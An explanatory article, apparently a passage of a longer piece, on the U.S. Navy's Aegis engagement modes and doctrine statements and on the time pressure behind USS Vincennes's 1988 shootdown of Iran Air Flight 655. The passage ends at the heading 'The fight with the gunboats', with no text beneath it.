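# Aegis engagement modes and the USS Vincennes shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655

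## The ship, the Gulf in 1988 and the terms needed

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner took off at 0647Z. Z, or Zulu, is Greenwich time, which the Navy used in its records; local time in Iran was three and a half hours ahead. Vincennes was then fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, in a chase that took the ship into Iranian territorial waters. Within minutes the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14, an American-built fighter that Iran had bought before its 1979 revolution. They called the aircraft by radio several times and got no reply. At 0654:22Z the ship launched two missiles. The first struck 21 seconds later, eight nautical miles from the ship and at 13,500 feet. Flight 655 had climbed steadily since take-off,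 had stayed inside its assigned airway, and had sent the identification code that the Bandar Abbas tower gave it.

Most of the public evidence about those seven minutes comes from the report of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team had the ship's magnetic tapes, which hold the radar data and the buttons most console operators pressed. The team could not recover the same data for the positions of the captain and his two closest advisers, and it did not have the airliner's flight recorders. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added their own judgments. They did not always agree about which mistakes mattered.

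### What Aegis does

Aegis is the U.S. Navy system that joins a ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles to find, track and engage targets. The first ship to carry it, USS Ticonderoga, entered service in 1983, according to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). USS Vincennes was the third ship to carry it.

The Navy wanted such a system because its Cold War planners expected Soviet aircraft, ships and submarines to fire many anti-ship missiles at an aircraft carrier and its escorts, timed to arrive together. Older ships were too slow to counter such an attack because they searched with rotating radars and relied heavily on their crews to pass targets from one console to the next. They also could not engage enough attackers at once, because their air-defence missiles needed a guidance radar pointed at the target for the whole flight. A ship with two such radars could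 engage two attackers at a time.

Aegis finds and follows contacts with the SPY-1 radar, which has flat antennas fixed to the ship's superstructure. The radar steers its beams electronically, so it can search the sky and follow known contacts at the same time. The U.S. Navy gives its capacity as more than 100 targets. On 3 July it picked up Flight 655 at 47 nautical miles, 900 feet above the runway at Bandar Abbas. The radar sends its measurements to the command and decision computers, which keep a file on each contact and add data from other sensors and, over a data link, from other ships.

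The crew saw the result on the large screen displays (LSDs) and on a small screen called the character readout (CRO). The LSDs, four panels each 42 inches square, showed a map with a symbol for every contact and a line marking its course and speed. An operator could attach a short label to a symbol, such as "F-14". The LSDs could not show current altitude. For that, an operator had to select the contact on his own console, which the crew called hooking it, and read the figures on the CRO.

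The last part of the chain is the Standard Missile 2 (SM-2). Aegis steers it for most of its flight. In the final seconds, a narrow-beam radar on the ship, called an illuminator, lights up the target so that the missile can home on the reflection. Because each missile needs an illuminator only for those seconds, one illuminator can serve several missiles in turn. The engagement mode the crew chooses determines how many of these steps require a human order.

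Nothing in this chain can distinguish an airliner from a fighter. Crowe wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense report that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people still had to make that decision. The radar operators in Vincennes could not judge a contact's size, although an A300 is nearly three times as long as an F-14. Aegis normally gives a crew time to decide, because it detects contacts so far away. Crowe also pointed out that a ship 47 miles from an airfield loses most of that advantage.

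### The combat information center

The captain of a modern warship fights from the combat information center (CIC), a darkened room full of consoles. On 3 July Captain Will Rogers was there, and his second in command was on the bridge. Six jobs in the CIC matter to the case.

| Post | What he did on 3 July |
|---|---|
| Captain | Commanded the ship, and turned the firing key, the physical switch without which no missile could leave |
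| Tactical action officer (TAO) | Ran the battle with the gunboats, including the guns and the ship's course and speed |
| Golf Whiskey (GW) | Sat at the captain's left, advised him on the air threat and spoke by radio to higher command |
| Anti-air warfare coordinator (AAWC) | Worked the console that orders air engagements |
| Tactical information coordinator (TIC) | A petty officer who passed on details of air contacts, among them range and altitude |
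| Identification supervisor (IDS) | A petty officer who questioned contacts electronically and announced what they appeared to be |

Only the captain and the tactical action officer could order a shot.

The captain's standing orders contained that rule and expressly denied the power to officers who did GW's kind of work. "Golf Whiskey" was strictly the radio call sign of whoever commanded air defence for the whole American force in the area. The task force had given that duty to Rogers, but his crew used the name for the officer who carried it out for him. Rogers also ran the room by what the Navy calls command by negation, in which subordinates act on their own judgment unless the captain stops them. He made the final decision on missiles but did not expect to check the figures he based it on, and he told investigators that his operators could read a CRO better than he could.

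The captain received most of his information by ear. The men in the combat information center (CIC) wore headsets and talked over numbered voice circuits called nets. Net 15 was meant for the captain and a few coordinators. On 3 July other operators had also plugged into it, and one witness said it was hard to get information across.

The commander of Joint Task Force Middle East, aboard USS Coronado in Bahrain, was above Vincennes in the chain of command. Rogers, through GW, told him that Vincennes meant to fire if the aircraft did not turn away, and the commander agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. He could not check, in the minutes available, what they told him about the aircraft.

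### Tracks and identification

Aegis assigns a track number (TN) to each contact it follows, which is then called a track. Flight 655 had two track numbers. Vincennes first listed it as TN 4474. About a minute after take-off, the frigate USS Sides, roughly 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft over the data link as TN 4131. The computers in Vincennes matched the two reports and kept TN 4131.

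Identification friend or foe (IFF) is separate from tracking. A ship sends a coded radio signal, and the aircraft's transponder sends a coded reply, which crews call a squawk. Replies come in several modes. Modes I and II are military. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, which can also report altitude (Mode C). American and allied forces use Mode IV, which is encrypted, to recognise one another. Flight 655 sent Mode III, code 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit it. American intelligence had linked Mode II, code 1100, with Iranian F-14s.

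IFF can prove that an aircraft is a friend but is much weaker at proving anything else. The U.S. Department of Defense noted that Iranian military aircraft had used every mode and at times flew along the commercial air routes. Iranian F-4 fighters that threatened American ships in April 1988 had sent no reply at all. So a Mode III reply did not convince a wary crew that an aircraft was harmless. A Mode II reply did point to a military aircraft, but an operator could attribute it to the wrong one. Aegis matched IFF replies to tracks before it showed them on a CRO. However, the identification supervisor also had a remote control indicator (RCI), which displayed replies from whatever range interval he had set it to search, whether or not they belonged to the track he was watching.

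### The tanker war and the attack on USS Stark

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980. In 1984 Iraq began attacking ships carrying Iranian oil, to cut Iran's income, and Iran hit back at tankers trading with the other Gulf states. These attacks by both sides became known as the tanker war. By 1987 Iran was relying mostly on its Revolutionary Guard's small, fast boats, armed with rockets and machine guns, and the U.S. Department of Defense counted 88 Iranian attacks on ships that year. The United States began escorting Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag the same year. Iran saw the escorts as a provocation and laid mines in response.

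The worst American loss came on 17 May 1987, when an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark, which was patrolling in international waters, and killed 37 of its crew. Hunt and Arevalo (2022), of the Navy's history office, put the wounded at 21. Iraq apologised. The Los Angeles Times (1987), citing the Pentagon, reported that the pilot had believed his target was inside the zone Iran had closed to foreign shipping, but that American tracking data put the frigate 10 to 15 miles outside it.

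Stark did not fire a shot, and equipment had little to do with it. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation report, re-released by the U.S. Navy (2018), describes a crew that did not believe it was in danger. The watch knew that the Mirage could carry Exocets but assumed it would pass at least 11 miles away, and began collecting data for the routine report they would owe afterwards. The weapons control officer's chair was empty, and the technician who worked the fire-control radar had left on personal business. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that can shoot down incoming missiles by itself when set to automatic, was on standby.

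A minute-by-minute account in *Proceedings*, the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute, identifies a moment when the outcome might have changed. Six minutes before the first missile struck, a radar operator asked the tactical action officer for permission to warn the Mirage off, and the officer told him to wait. Two minutes later the pilot turned towards the ship, and nobody in CIC noticed for another two minutes. Iraqi aircraft flew near American ships every day, and Iraq was close to being an ally.

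Sharp concluded that the Stark's weapons, properly used, could have defended it. He charged the captain with laxness, and the Navy let both the captain and the tactical action officer resign without courts-martial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Captains who went to the Gulf after that knew the danger of waiting to defend their ships. Fogarty later listed the Stark attack among the factors in Rogers's decision to fire.

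### When a ship could fire first

Rules of engagement are the orders that set out when a commander may use force. In the Gulf, a ship had to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile and engaging it, unless the aircraft had committed a hostile act or was showing hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack, and hostile intent is the threat of an imminent attack, which a captain has to infer from such things as course, speed, altitude, electronic emissions and silence on the radio.

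The exception for hostile intent predated the Stark attack. Sharp found that the rules in force in May 1987 had already allowed the frigate to defend itself without taking the first hit. Crowe described the revision that followed as a clarification that commanders did not have to be shot at before responding and had an unambiguous duty to protect their units. The revision mainly changed the emphasis, but emphasis matters a good deal to a captain with a few minutes to decide. The standing operation order for the Middle East Force included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." A supplement dated September 1986 ranked a suicide attack as the most serious threat and described the likely attacker as a craft that behaved normally until the last moment, so a captain who took it seriously would have had little reason to be reassured by an aircraft flying like an airliner.

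The same order set out a series of warnings to give before firing. After radio calls, a ship could lock its fire-control radar onto the aircraft, fire flares, train its guns or fire warning shots. In September 1987 the Joint Chiefs of Staff also issued a notice to all the Gulf states that aircraft should listen on the international distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves. Some of these steps would warn only military pilots. A radar lock, for example, would alert a fighter pilot at once, but airliners do not normally carry equipment that detects one.

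### From April to July 1988

On 14 April 1988 the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts struck an Iranian mine. Four days later the United States attacked two Iranian oil platforms in retaliation, and Iran sent out ships and aircraft. American forces sank or badly damaged two Iranian frigates and a missile boat. Eleven F-4s took off from Bandar Abbas during the day, and the cruiser USS Wainwright fired at and damaged one that kept approaching despite repeated warnings. Most of this happened in the waters where Vincennes would shoot down Flight 655 eleven weeks later. The battle set an awkward precedent, because Iranian fighters had flown from Bandar Abbas during a surface fight. The Navy ordered Vincennes to the Gulf on 20 April, two days after the battle.

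Bandar Abbas was the only airport in the southern Gulf area that Iranian airliners and Iranian military aircraft both used. On 3 July it had about six working F-4s and at least one F-14, which had arrived in late June. The task force had warned its ships about the F-14. Ten civil flights were scheduled that day. Flight 655, the first, was due out at 0620Z and left 27 minutes late. Its route, the airway Amber 59, was 20 miles wide at the Bandar Abbas end and led almost over Vincennes. Ships could not keep clear of such routes, because the 18 that crossed the Gulf covered at least half of its navigable water.

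The crew in CIC therefore could not tell from a departure alone whether an aircraft was an airliner or a fighter. Task force orders required ships to label all tracks originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy" until something showed otherwise. An operator in Vincennes gave Flight 655 that label as it crossed the coast. After the shootdown, General Crist said he would have the word "all" in that order corrected.

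## How the Aegis modes divide the decision to fire between crew and computer

Firing a missile from an Aegis ship means picking out a track, judging what it is, deciding to engage it, working out a firing solution (which missile to launch, when, and which illuminator will guide it at the end) and releasing the weapon. The crew can do nearly all of this itself or leave some of it to the computer.

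Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, gives a detailed public account of the Aegis modes. Scharre visited the Aegis Training and Readiness Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, where its commander, Captain Pete Galluch, explained the modes and had a crew demonstrate each one in mock engagements on a simulator. The Navy would not let Scharre record the exact commands.

### The four modes

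| Mode | What the computer does | What a person must do | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the contact and displays it | Direct the whole engagement and order the launch | Nothing launches |
| Semi-Auto | Also generates part of the firing solution | Make the final decision and order the launch | Nothing launches |
| Auto SM | Does more of the engagement | Take a positive action before launch | Nothing launches |
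| Auto-Special | Runs the whole engagement against any track that meets set conditions | Nothing, once the mode and the firing key are on | The missile launches |

For the Manual shot, Galluch's team put a simulated track on the screen and he ordered them to target it. Three sailors worked on the firing solution and called out each step as they finished it. The tactical action officer turned the firing key, Galluch gave the order to fire, and a sailor pressed the button. The whole process took well under a minute by Scharre's watch. Semi-Auto took less than half as long because the computer generated part of the firing solution.

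Auto SM (the letters presumably stand for Standard Missile) automates more of the work than Semi-Auto does. Scharre does not list the additional automated steps, so an outsider cannot tell exactly how the two modes differ. The name is misleading, since a person still has to act before anything launches.

Once the crew has switched on Auto-Special, the computer fires at anything that meets the conditions, and nobody has to approve the shot. In the simulator, a sailor reported that the missiles were away only a few seconds after the key was turned.

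The main change comes between Auto SM and Auto-Special. If the crew freezes or is looking elsewhere, the ship does not fire in Manual, Semi-Auto or Auto SM, but it does in Auto-Special. This is command by negation, as Captain Rogers practised it, with a computer in place of the subordinate.

Scharre, like many writers on autonomous weapons, says a human is "in the loop" when the weapon cannot fire without him and "on the loop" when he can only intervene to stop it. Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis software for the Navy, uses the first term differently. In an interview with The War Zone, *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*, he described operators in the loop as people who know what the system is doing and can veto it. Scharre would call that on the loop. An official assurance that a human remains in the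 loop therefore means little unless the official explains whether the human must approve the shot or can only stop it.

### Singer's list, and what can be known about 1988

P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) lists a different set of four modes: semiautomatic, automatic special, automatic and casualty. In Singer's semiautomatic mode, people and the computer decide together when to shoot and at what. In automatic special, people set the priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer works out how to meet them. In automatic, the operators still receive the data, but the system can work without them. In casualty, the system does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit.

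The two lists conflict. Singer's has no manual mode, and his automatic special comes second of four in independence, whereas Scharre's Auto-Special is the most independent mode. Singer's "casualty" mode is also odd, because sailors use the word for broken equipment as well as injured people. The U.S. Department of Defense report on the shootdown, for example, recorded a "gun casualty" in one of Vincennes's mounts. A casualty mode would more naturally be a way of running the system with parts of it broken than a last-ditch setting for a doomed ship. That is a guess from naval vocabulary, and Singer may have had a source who described the mode as a last-ditch setting.

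Scharre's list is better sourced, since the officer in charge of Aegis training gave it to him and then demonstrated it. Navy documents support it only in part. *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text for gunners, has no list of engagement modes. It calls Aegis the first Navy system capable of a fully automatic reaction to intense air warfare, and explains that operators control it by setting conditions for automatic action. Scharre's account agrees with both points. Calabrese also told The War Zone that Aegis could in theory have operated fully autonomously from the first day, and that the crew decided whether to use it that way. He has a commercial interest, since he works for a company that sells the system, but his claims agree with the Navy text.

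None of this shows what the choices in Vincennes were called. Scharre saw the system as the Navy taught it almost thirty years later, and Galluch told him that "Aegis today is not the Aegis of Vincennes." Scharre's retelling of the shootdown is also less careful than his reporting from Dahlgren. He writes that an Iranian F-14 took off close to the airliner, but the Department of Defense listed a C-130 transport plane that left about seven minutes after the airliner.

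Singer wrote that Aegis was in semiautomatic mode when Vincennes fired in 1988. He may well be right, but the Department's published findings on the ship's settings do not name a mode for the SM-2 missiles and give only indirect evidence. As Flight 655 came within about 20 miles, the operator supervising the missiles repeatedly pressed the button that requests an illuminator, and the computer rejected each request because the officer responsible had not authorised it. The missiles left 17 seconds after Rogers turned the firing key, far longer than the few heartbeats Scharre counted in Auto-Special. A ship in Auto-Special would not have behaved this way against this track, but Manual, Semi-Auto and Auto SM all remain possible.

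### Doctrine statements

A crew enters doctrine statements, if-then rules that make Aegis act on any track that meets set conditions, rather than simply switching the whole ship from Manual to Auto-Special. "Doctrine" has this narrow meaning only in discussions of the computer. The Navy also uses the word for a ship's written fighting instructions, and when General Crist wrote that Rogers had changed his "battle doctrine" for the Gulf, he meant who sat where and did what.

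A statement consists of conditions and an action. The conditions might cover a track's range, speed, altitude, heading or current identity, and the action might be anything from sounding an alert to launching a missile. Scharre's four modes apply to the statements that deal with weapons, because each of those statements has its own degree of automation. A captain can have one statement that puts aircraft under Auto SM and, at the same time, another that puts cruise missiles, which leave less time to respond, under Auto-Special.

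According to Galluch, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors meets months before a deployment to consider the mission, the region and the intelligence, then recommends a set of statements to the captain. A destroyer bound for the western Pacific might have different statements from one bound for the Gulf. On arrival, the crew switches them on with the weapons disabled to see whether local traffic would trigger them. Some statements are for ordinary conditions, when there is time to look at each contact. Others are for when there are more attackers than the watch can handle, and the crew can group those so that a single button activates them all.

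Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine. He can delegate that power to the tactical action officer, but only in writing. Galluch said a ship never sails with weapons doctrine active unless it expects a fight, and he had spent months at a time in the Gulf with none active but everything tested and ready.

Scharre thinks this makes Aegis different from the Army's Patriot air-defence missile, whose crews shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Patriot operators chose from a handful of modes whose rules engineers had written years earlier. An Aegis captain approves his own rules, so the automation carries out his intentions rather than a designer's. The contrast is fair, though Scharre drew it after a day with the Navy's best instructors. He does not dwell on its limit, which is that a statement expresses the captain's intention only for the situations he had in mind when he approved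 it. The computer will also apply the rule in situations he did not imagine.

### What Vincennes had entered on 3 July

The U.S. Department of Defense published a censored list of the doctrine statements in Vincennes that day, with the entire first entry removed. The remaining entries cover IFF, identification, alerts, dropped tracks and the radar, so the missing one may cover weapons, but the public text does not confirm this.

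The IFF rule made Aegis interrogate every air and surface track beyond five miles, out to a limit that censors deleted, once a minute in Modes I, II, III and C. Aegis therefore interrogated Flight 655 automatically in the military modes throughout its approach, and the tapes record no military reply. The Mode II reply that led the crew to identify the aircraft as an F-14 came from the identification supervisor's readout, which was separate from this routine.

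The identification rule was labeled HIFASTTHR, presumably for "high, fast threat". If a track that the crew had not yet identified was 30 miles or more away and flying at 55,000 feet or higher and at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, the rule marked it "assumed enemy". Flight 655 never exceeded 13,500 feet and was doing 383 knots when the missiles reached it, so the rule could not have applied to it. Nor would it have applied to a normal Iranian F-14, since the ones American ships had observed patrolled at 350 to 400 knots and reached 500 to 550 on interceptions. An operator, not the computer, gave Flight 655 the similar label "unknown assumed enemy".

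By their published conditions, the alert rules should have warned the crew about Flight 655 at least once, but the Department recorded that no target tripped the alert doctrine during the engagement. One rule was to warn the crew of any inbound air track between 45 and 55 miles away, at any height up to 90,000 feet. A second covered inbound air tracks between 15 and 30 miles, and two more covered surface contacts that would pass within a few miles of the ship. Flight 655 first appeared at 47 miles and then flew almost straight at Vincennes through the whole 15-to-30-mile band.

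It gave no reason alongside that finding. The most likely reason is that the crew had entered the alerts without switching them on. The investigators asked their analysts about doctrine "enabled and entered", which implies that a doctrine statement could be one without the other. They also described the IFF and drop-track rules as activated but did not use that word for the alerts. The published conditions may also be incomplete. Whatever the cause, an alert would have given the crew no new information, because they had already challenged the aircraft by radio and called it an F-14 by the time it came within 30 miles.

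A drop-track rule, which removes tracks from the system without an operator's order, was also active, but censors deleted its conditions. The last entry contained radar instructions. The crew had the SPY-1 radar on high power from just south of west, through north, to just south of east, and on low power to the south. The high-power sector covered the Iranian coast and Bandar Abbas.

All these rules helped the crew find, question and sort contacts. None of the rules in the visible part of the list allowed the computer to fire.

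### One ship, several settings

Vincennes's weapons were not all under the same control. One of its two Phalanx guns was out of order. The other was in "AAW AUTO", the automatic setting against air targets, but "hold fire" was on, so it could not shoot until somebody released it. At the same time, the SM-2s needed authorization from Rogers or his tactical action officer, and the crew was aiming and firing the five-inch guns at boats.

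Automation on the Vincennes differed by weapon on 3 July, so it makes little sense to ask how automated the ship was as a whole. The Phalanx was in automatic and could fire on its own, while the crew needed the captain's approval to fire the missiles.

### The firing key and other ways to stop

The firing key is part of the Fire Inhibit Switch. When a sailor inserts the key, a red light comes on. Turning it to the right changes the light to green and makes the weapons live. With the key at red or out of the switch, no voltage can reach the missiles, regardless of the computer's firing decision, so a crew can safely test its doctrine at sea.

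The key works the same way in all four modes. In the Auto-Special demonstration, Scharre noticed that the key was still at red after the crew had enabled the mode. When Galluch gave the order, the tactical action officer turned it to green, the computer fired, and the officer immediately turned it back. Scharre wrote that he felt cheated, but then realized that the crew's distrust was the point. Although Auto-Special is the one mode that does not need a person to fire, in practice the Navy had added one.

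That protection depends on how long the key stays at green. A crew that turns it for a single shot has approved that shot. But a captain who expects missiles at any moment will want to leave it at green, and an Auto-Special statement will then fire without anyone approving the shot. In Manual, people have already decided to fire, and turning the key is one more deliberate act, as it was aboard Vincennes.

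A crew can also stop a missile after launch. Galluch had his team let the computer take one more simulated shot in Auto-Special, then ordered them to abort. They pushed a button, and a few seconds later the missile disappeared from the radar, destroyed in flight. Withholding the illuminator in the last seconds should have much the same effect. These measures only help a crew that has come to doubt its target, and the people who fired at Flight 655 did not doubt theirs while the missiles were in the air.

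### The time budget against a missile

The automatic modes exist mainly to counter missiles that fly just above the waves. A radar cannot detect such a missile until it comes over the horizon. A standard approximation for that distance, in nautical miles, is 1.23 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in feet. Using round figures of 50 feet for the radar and 16 feet for the missile, the distance is about 13.6 miles. As a check, the formula gives 46 miles for a target at 900 feet, close to the 47 miles at which Vincennes first detected Flight 655 at that height.

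A subsonic missile like the Exocet covers about 10 miles a minute, so it would reach the ship 82 seconds after it appeared. A supersonic missile flying at 1,500 knots, roughly the speed of the Soviet Moskit, covers 25 miles a minute and would arrive in 33 seconds.

The crew's own time comes out of that. Scharre did not publish exact figures, so suppose 45 seconds for a Manual shot, 20 for Semi-Auto and 5 for Auto-Special. He gave no time for Auto SM, which should fall between Semi-Auto and Auto-Special. The SM-2 then has to fly out to meet the attacker. The missiles fired at Flight 655 covered eight miles in 21 seconds, and at the same average speed the interceptions would happen at these distances from the ship:

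| Mode | Assumed time to fire | Subsonic missile (82 seconds) | Supersonic missile (33 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 45 seconds | About 4 miles | The ship is hit before it fires |
| Semi-Auto | 20 seconds | About 7 miles | About 2.5 miles |
| Auto-Special | 5 seconds | About 9 miles | About 5.5 miles |

Manual is fast enough against one subsonic missile, but if the first SM-2 misses, about 26 seconds remain, too few for another Manual shot. A crew in Auto-Special would still have more than 50 seconds. Manual fails against the supersonic missile, and Semi-Auto is doubtful. The figure of 2.5 miles is generous, because an SM-2 starts from rest and flies its first few miles at less than its average speed. The table also assumes that the radar has a firm track the moment the missile crosses the horizon. Weather can help the defender, though. On 3 July a duct, a layer of air that carries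 radar waves along the surface, greatly extended Vincennes's detection range.

Galluch made the same argument without calculations. He said manual control works well against one or two threats, but a watch of ten or twelve people who are also controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting patrol boats can miss a missile coming from another direction.

In the simulator, however, the captain ordered the crew to target a track already on the screen, so the crew never had to identify it. The time savings in the table all come from the mechanics of firing. Semi-Auto and Auto SM do not help a captain tell an airliner from a fighter. With Auto-Special, the captain does not have to make that judgment at the moment of firing because he made it in advance, when he approved the conditions. This is fairly safe for conditions such as a height of a few feet and a speed of 1,500 knots, which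 describe almost nothing except a missile. It is much less safe for an aircraft at medium height and ordinary speed. Such an aircraft also leaves the crew far more time. Vincennes tracked Flight 655 for seven minutes, many times longer than a crew needs to launch in any mode.

### The Red Sea since 2023

Crews have faced this problem since late 2023, when the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of north-western Yemen, began firing missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a chart in a Navy investigation showing that the Houthis had tried to attack U.S. Navy forces more than 200 times by December 2024. The Navy has said very little in public about which engagement modes its ships used against these attacks.

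In the best-documented engagement, on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which had been in the area for four days, mistakenly shot down an American F/A-18F fighter from the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and nearly hit another. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), equipment faults, including one in the radar of an E-2D warning aircraft, caused the ship's screens to show the fighters as "unknown". The team in Gettysburg's combat information center mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The Navy later spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

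The investigators do not appear to have blamed automatic firing. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy attributed the misidentification to too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group, poor cohesion in the group, and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". Forceful backup is the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when a superior is about to make a mistake. That criticism would be odd if the computer had fired by itself, so people aboard Gettysburg very probably ordered the shot, in a mode that required them to. If so, the human check was in place but did not help, because the crew had already decided what the aircraft were. Time pressure probably made this worse, since a crew that thinks it sees a cruise missile believes it has about a minute to act and will not use much of that time to question the identification.

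This one incident does not show what other captains did. Galluch was comfortable spending months in the Gulf with no weapons doctrine active. The Navy has not disclosed whether captains in the Red Sea, where a missile could arrive on any watch, also kept it inactive.

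## The first explanation: too little time

The Pentagon's account of the shootdown relied heavily on how little time Captain Rogers had. In this account, an unidentified aircraft took off during a gun battle and flew straight at the ship, and Rogers had a few minutes to decide whether it was about to attack him. Rear Admiral Fogarty and the two senior officers who reviewed his report, General Crist and Admiral Crowe, each made a version of this argument, though the three gave different figures for how long Rogers had.

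### The investigation

Crist ordered the inquiry on 3 July, the day of the shootdown, and assigned it to Fogarty, his director of policy and plans. Fogarty reached Bahrain on the evening of 5 July with five officers, and two more joined them within days. They first interviewed people aboard Vincennes, the frigate USS Sides, the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery (which had fought the gunboats alongside Vincennes) and the task force's flagship, Coronado. Formal hearings ran from 13 to 19 July. Fogarty had four officers designated as parties, the status for people whose conduct is in question in a Navy inquiry. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, they were Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force; Rogers; Rogers's tactical action officer; and Golf Whiskey (GW), Rogers's adviser on the air threat.

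A courier took the ship's tapes to the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, which signed for them on 6 July. Its analysts lost less than 1% of the data on one unimportant tape and sent their first results on 8 and 9 July, before the hearings opened. Some of the analysts then flew to Bahrain to compare what the operators remembered with what their consoles had shown and which buttons they had pressed.

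The two did not match. Fogarty asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why, but they arrived after the hearings had closed, so the four parties could not question them there. He signed his report on 28 July, 25 days after the shootdown. Crist endorsed it with changes on 5 August and Crowe on 18 August. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved it the next day.

Fogarty worked for the general whose forces he was investigating, which makes his opinions on who behaved reasonably easier to doubt. This matters less for the tape evidence, because witnesses aboard USS Sides also remembered the aircraft climbing and sending a Mode III code, the kind civil aircraft use.

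### What Fogarty concluded and recommended

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that no American sailor or officer had been negligent or culpable. He thought Iran shared the responsibility because it had let an airliner fly fairly low and close to a fight involving its own boats. He found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that "time compression", meaning too many events in too few minutes, had "played a significant role" in the shootdown.

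Fogarty also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on what the ship's computers showed. This opinion does not fit easily with Fogarty's others.

Most of Fogarty's recommendations were meant to prevent another shootdown. He wanted the United States to tell Iran that American ships would presume a fixed-wing aircraft crossing the Gulf to or from Iran harmless only if it flew above 25,000 feet. He also wanted the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, to redraw the Gulf's air routes and have airliners climb to that height over land before crossing the water. That would have been a substantial burden on a flight such as Iran Air 655, which was assigned an altitude of 14,000 feet on an airway 123 miles long.

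He also wanted clearer radio warnings. The existing warnings did not tell pilots exactly which aircraft the ship was calling, so he proposed adding the aircraft's Mode III code and its position relative to a landmark. Crist rejected this because the task force had already revised the wording. He also rejected the message to Iran, since ICAO was already dealing with the matter.

Fogarty asked the Navy to train crews among simulated airliners, for example by flying some target drones on airliner profiles close to hostile ones. He also asked for a stronger anti-air warfare coordinator (AAWC) in Vincennes, for GW to stop doubling as a radio talker, and for changes to the displays. He recommended leaving the rules of engagement unchanged.

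Fogarty also wanted a study of stress in ships like Vincennes, including whether the Navy could establish a psychological profile for the people who serve in them. Crist backed this and suggested that battle simulations measure how people perform at peak overload. Fogarty asked the Navy's Surgeon General to provide psychiatric help to the Vincennes crew as soon as possible.

### How long Rogers had

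Crist wrote that seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of Flight 655 and the decision to fire. This looks about half a minute too long, because Fogarty's team counted seven minutes and eight seconds from detection to the missile's impact, which came 38 seconds after Rogers turned the firing key.

Rogers did not know about the aircraft for nearly half of that time. Fogarty estimated that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and making his decision. Crist estimated about four minutes, and Crowe less than five. By Fogarty's estimate, counting back from the turn of the firing key, Rogers first heard of the threat at about 0650:25Z, when the aircraft was a little over 30 miles away. The crew was already calling it an F-14. Crist wrote that GW first told Rogers that an F-14 was closing and not answering calls, so Rogers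 probably never thought of it as simply unidentified.

Crist's shortest figure best supports the captain. He wrote that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide as the aircraft approached ten miles.

The next table shows the aircraft's progress alongside the other events of the captain's morning. The readings, taken at slightly different points within each minute, come from the ship's system data and from radio warnings that agreed with it.

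| Time (Z) | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | Speed (knots) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0649 | 40 | 4,000 | 303 | First radio warning to the aircraft; the after gun fires on approaching boats |
| 0650 | 34 | 6,160 | 334 | The crew reports an F-14; the forward gun jams |
| 0651 | 29 | 7,000 | 353 | Vincennes tells the task force it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
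| 0652 | 20 | 10,000 | 360 | Rogers holds fire |
| 0653 | 16 | 11,230 | 371 | Sides adds its own warning; reports of a descent begin |
| 0654 | 12 | 12,370 | 380 | Rogers turns the key at 0654:05, and the missiles leave at 0654:22 |

An aircraft covers six miles a minute at 360 knots and about 6.4 at 385 knots, Flight 655's speed when the missiles launched. Flight 655 therefore took roughly 97 seconds to close from 20 miles to 10. Everything that happened after Rogers decided not to fire at 20 miles had to fit into that time, including the 17 seconds between the turn of the firing key and the launch.

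Crowe said ten miles mattered because Rogers had to fire before the aircraft came much closer if he wanted room for another shot, and because he wanted to stay out of range of the Maverick, an air-to-surface missile. Rogers testified that his defensive missiles became less likely to hit inside ten miles. The U.S. Department of Defense gave the Maverick a maximum range of 13 miles, and Flight 655 came within that range about 15 seconds before Rogers turned the key. A fighter carrying Mavericks could have launched one by then.

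Crist wrote that Rogers decided to fire when the aircraft was nine miles away. According to the tapes, it was about 11.5 miles away when he turned the key and 10 miles away when the first missile left, so he acted slightly earlier than Crist's account suggests.

The ten-mile limit also depended on what the aircraft was carrying. The task force had warned its ships that Iran was working on fitting new weapons to fighters. There was no record of an F-14 using ordinary bombs against ships, and one attempting it would have had to come within two miles, which would have taken another 75 seconds. But Rogers could not see the aircraft, and waiting would have meant risking his ship on a guess about what weapons it carried.

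### The fight with the gunboats

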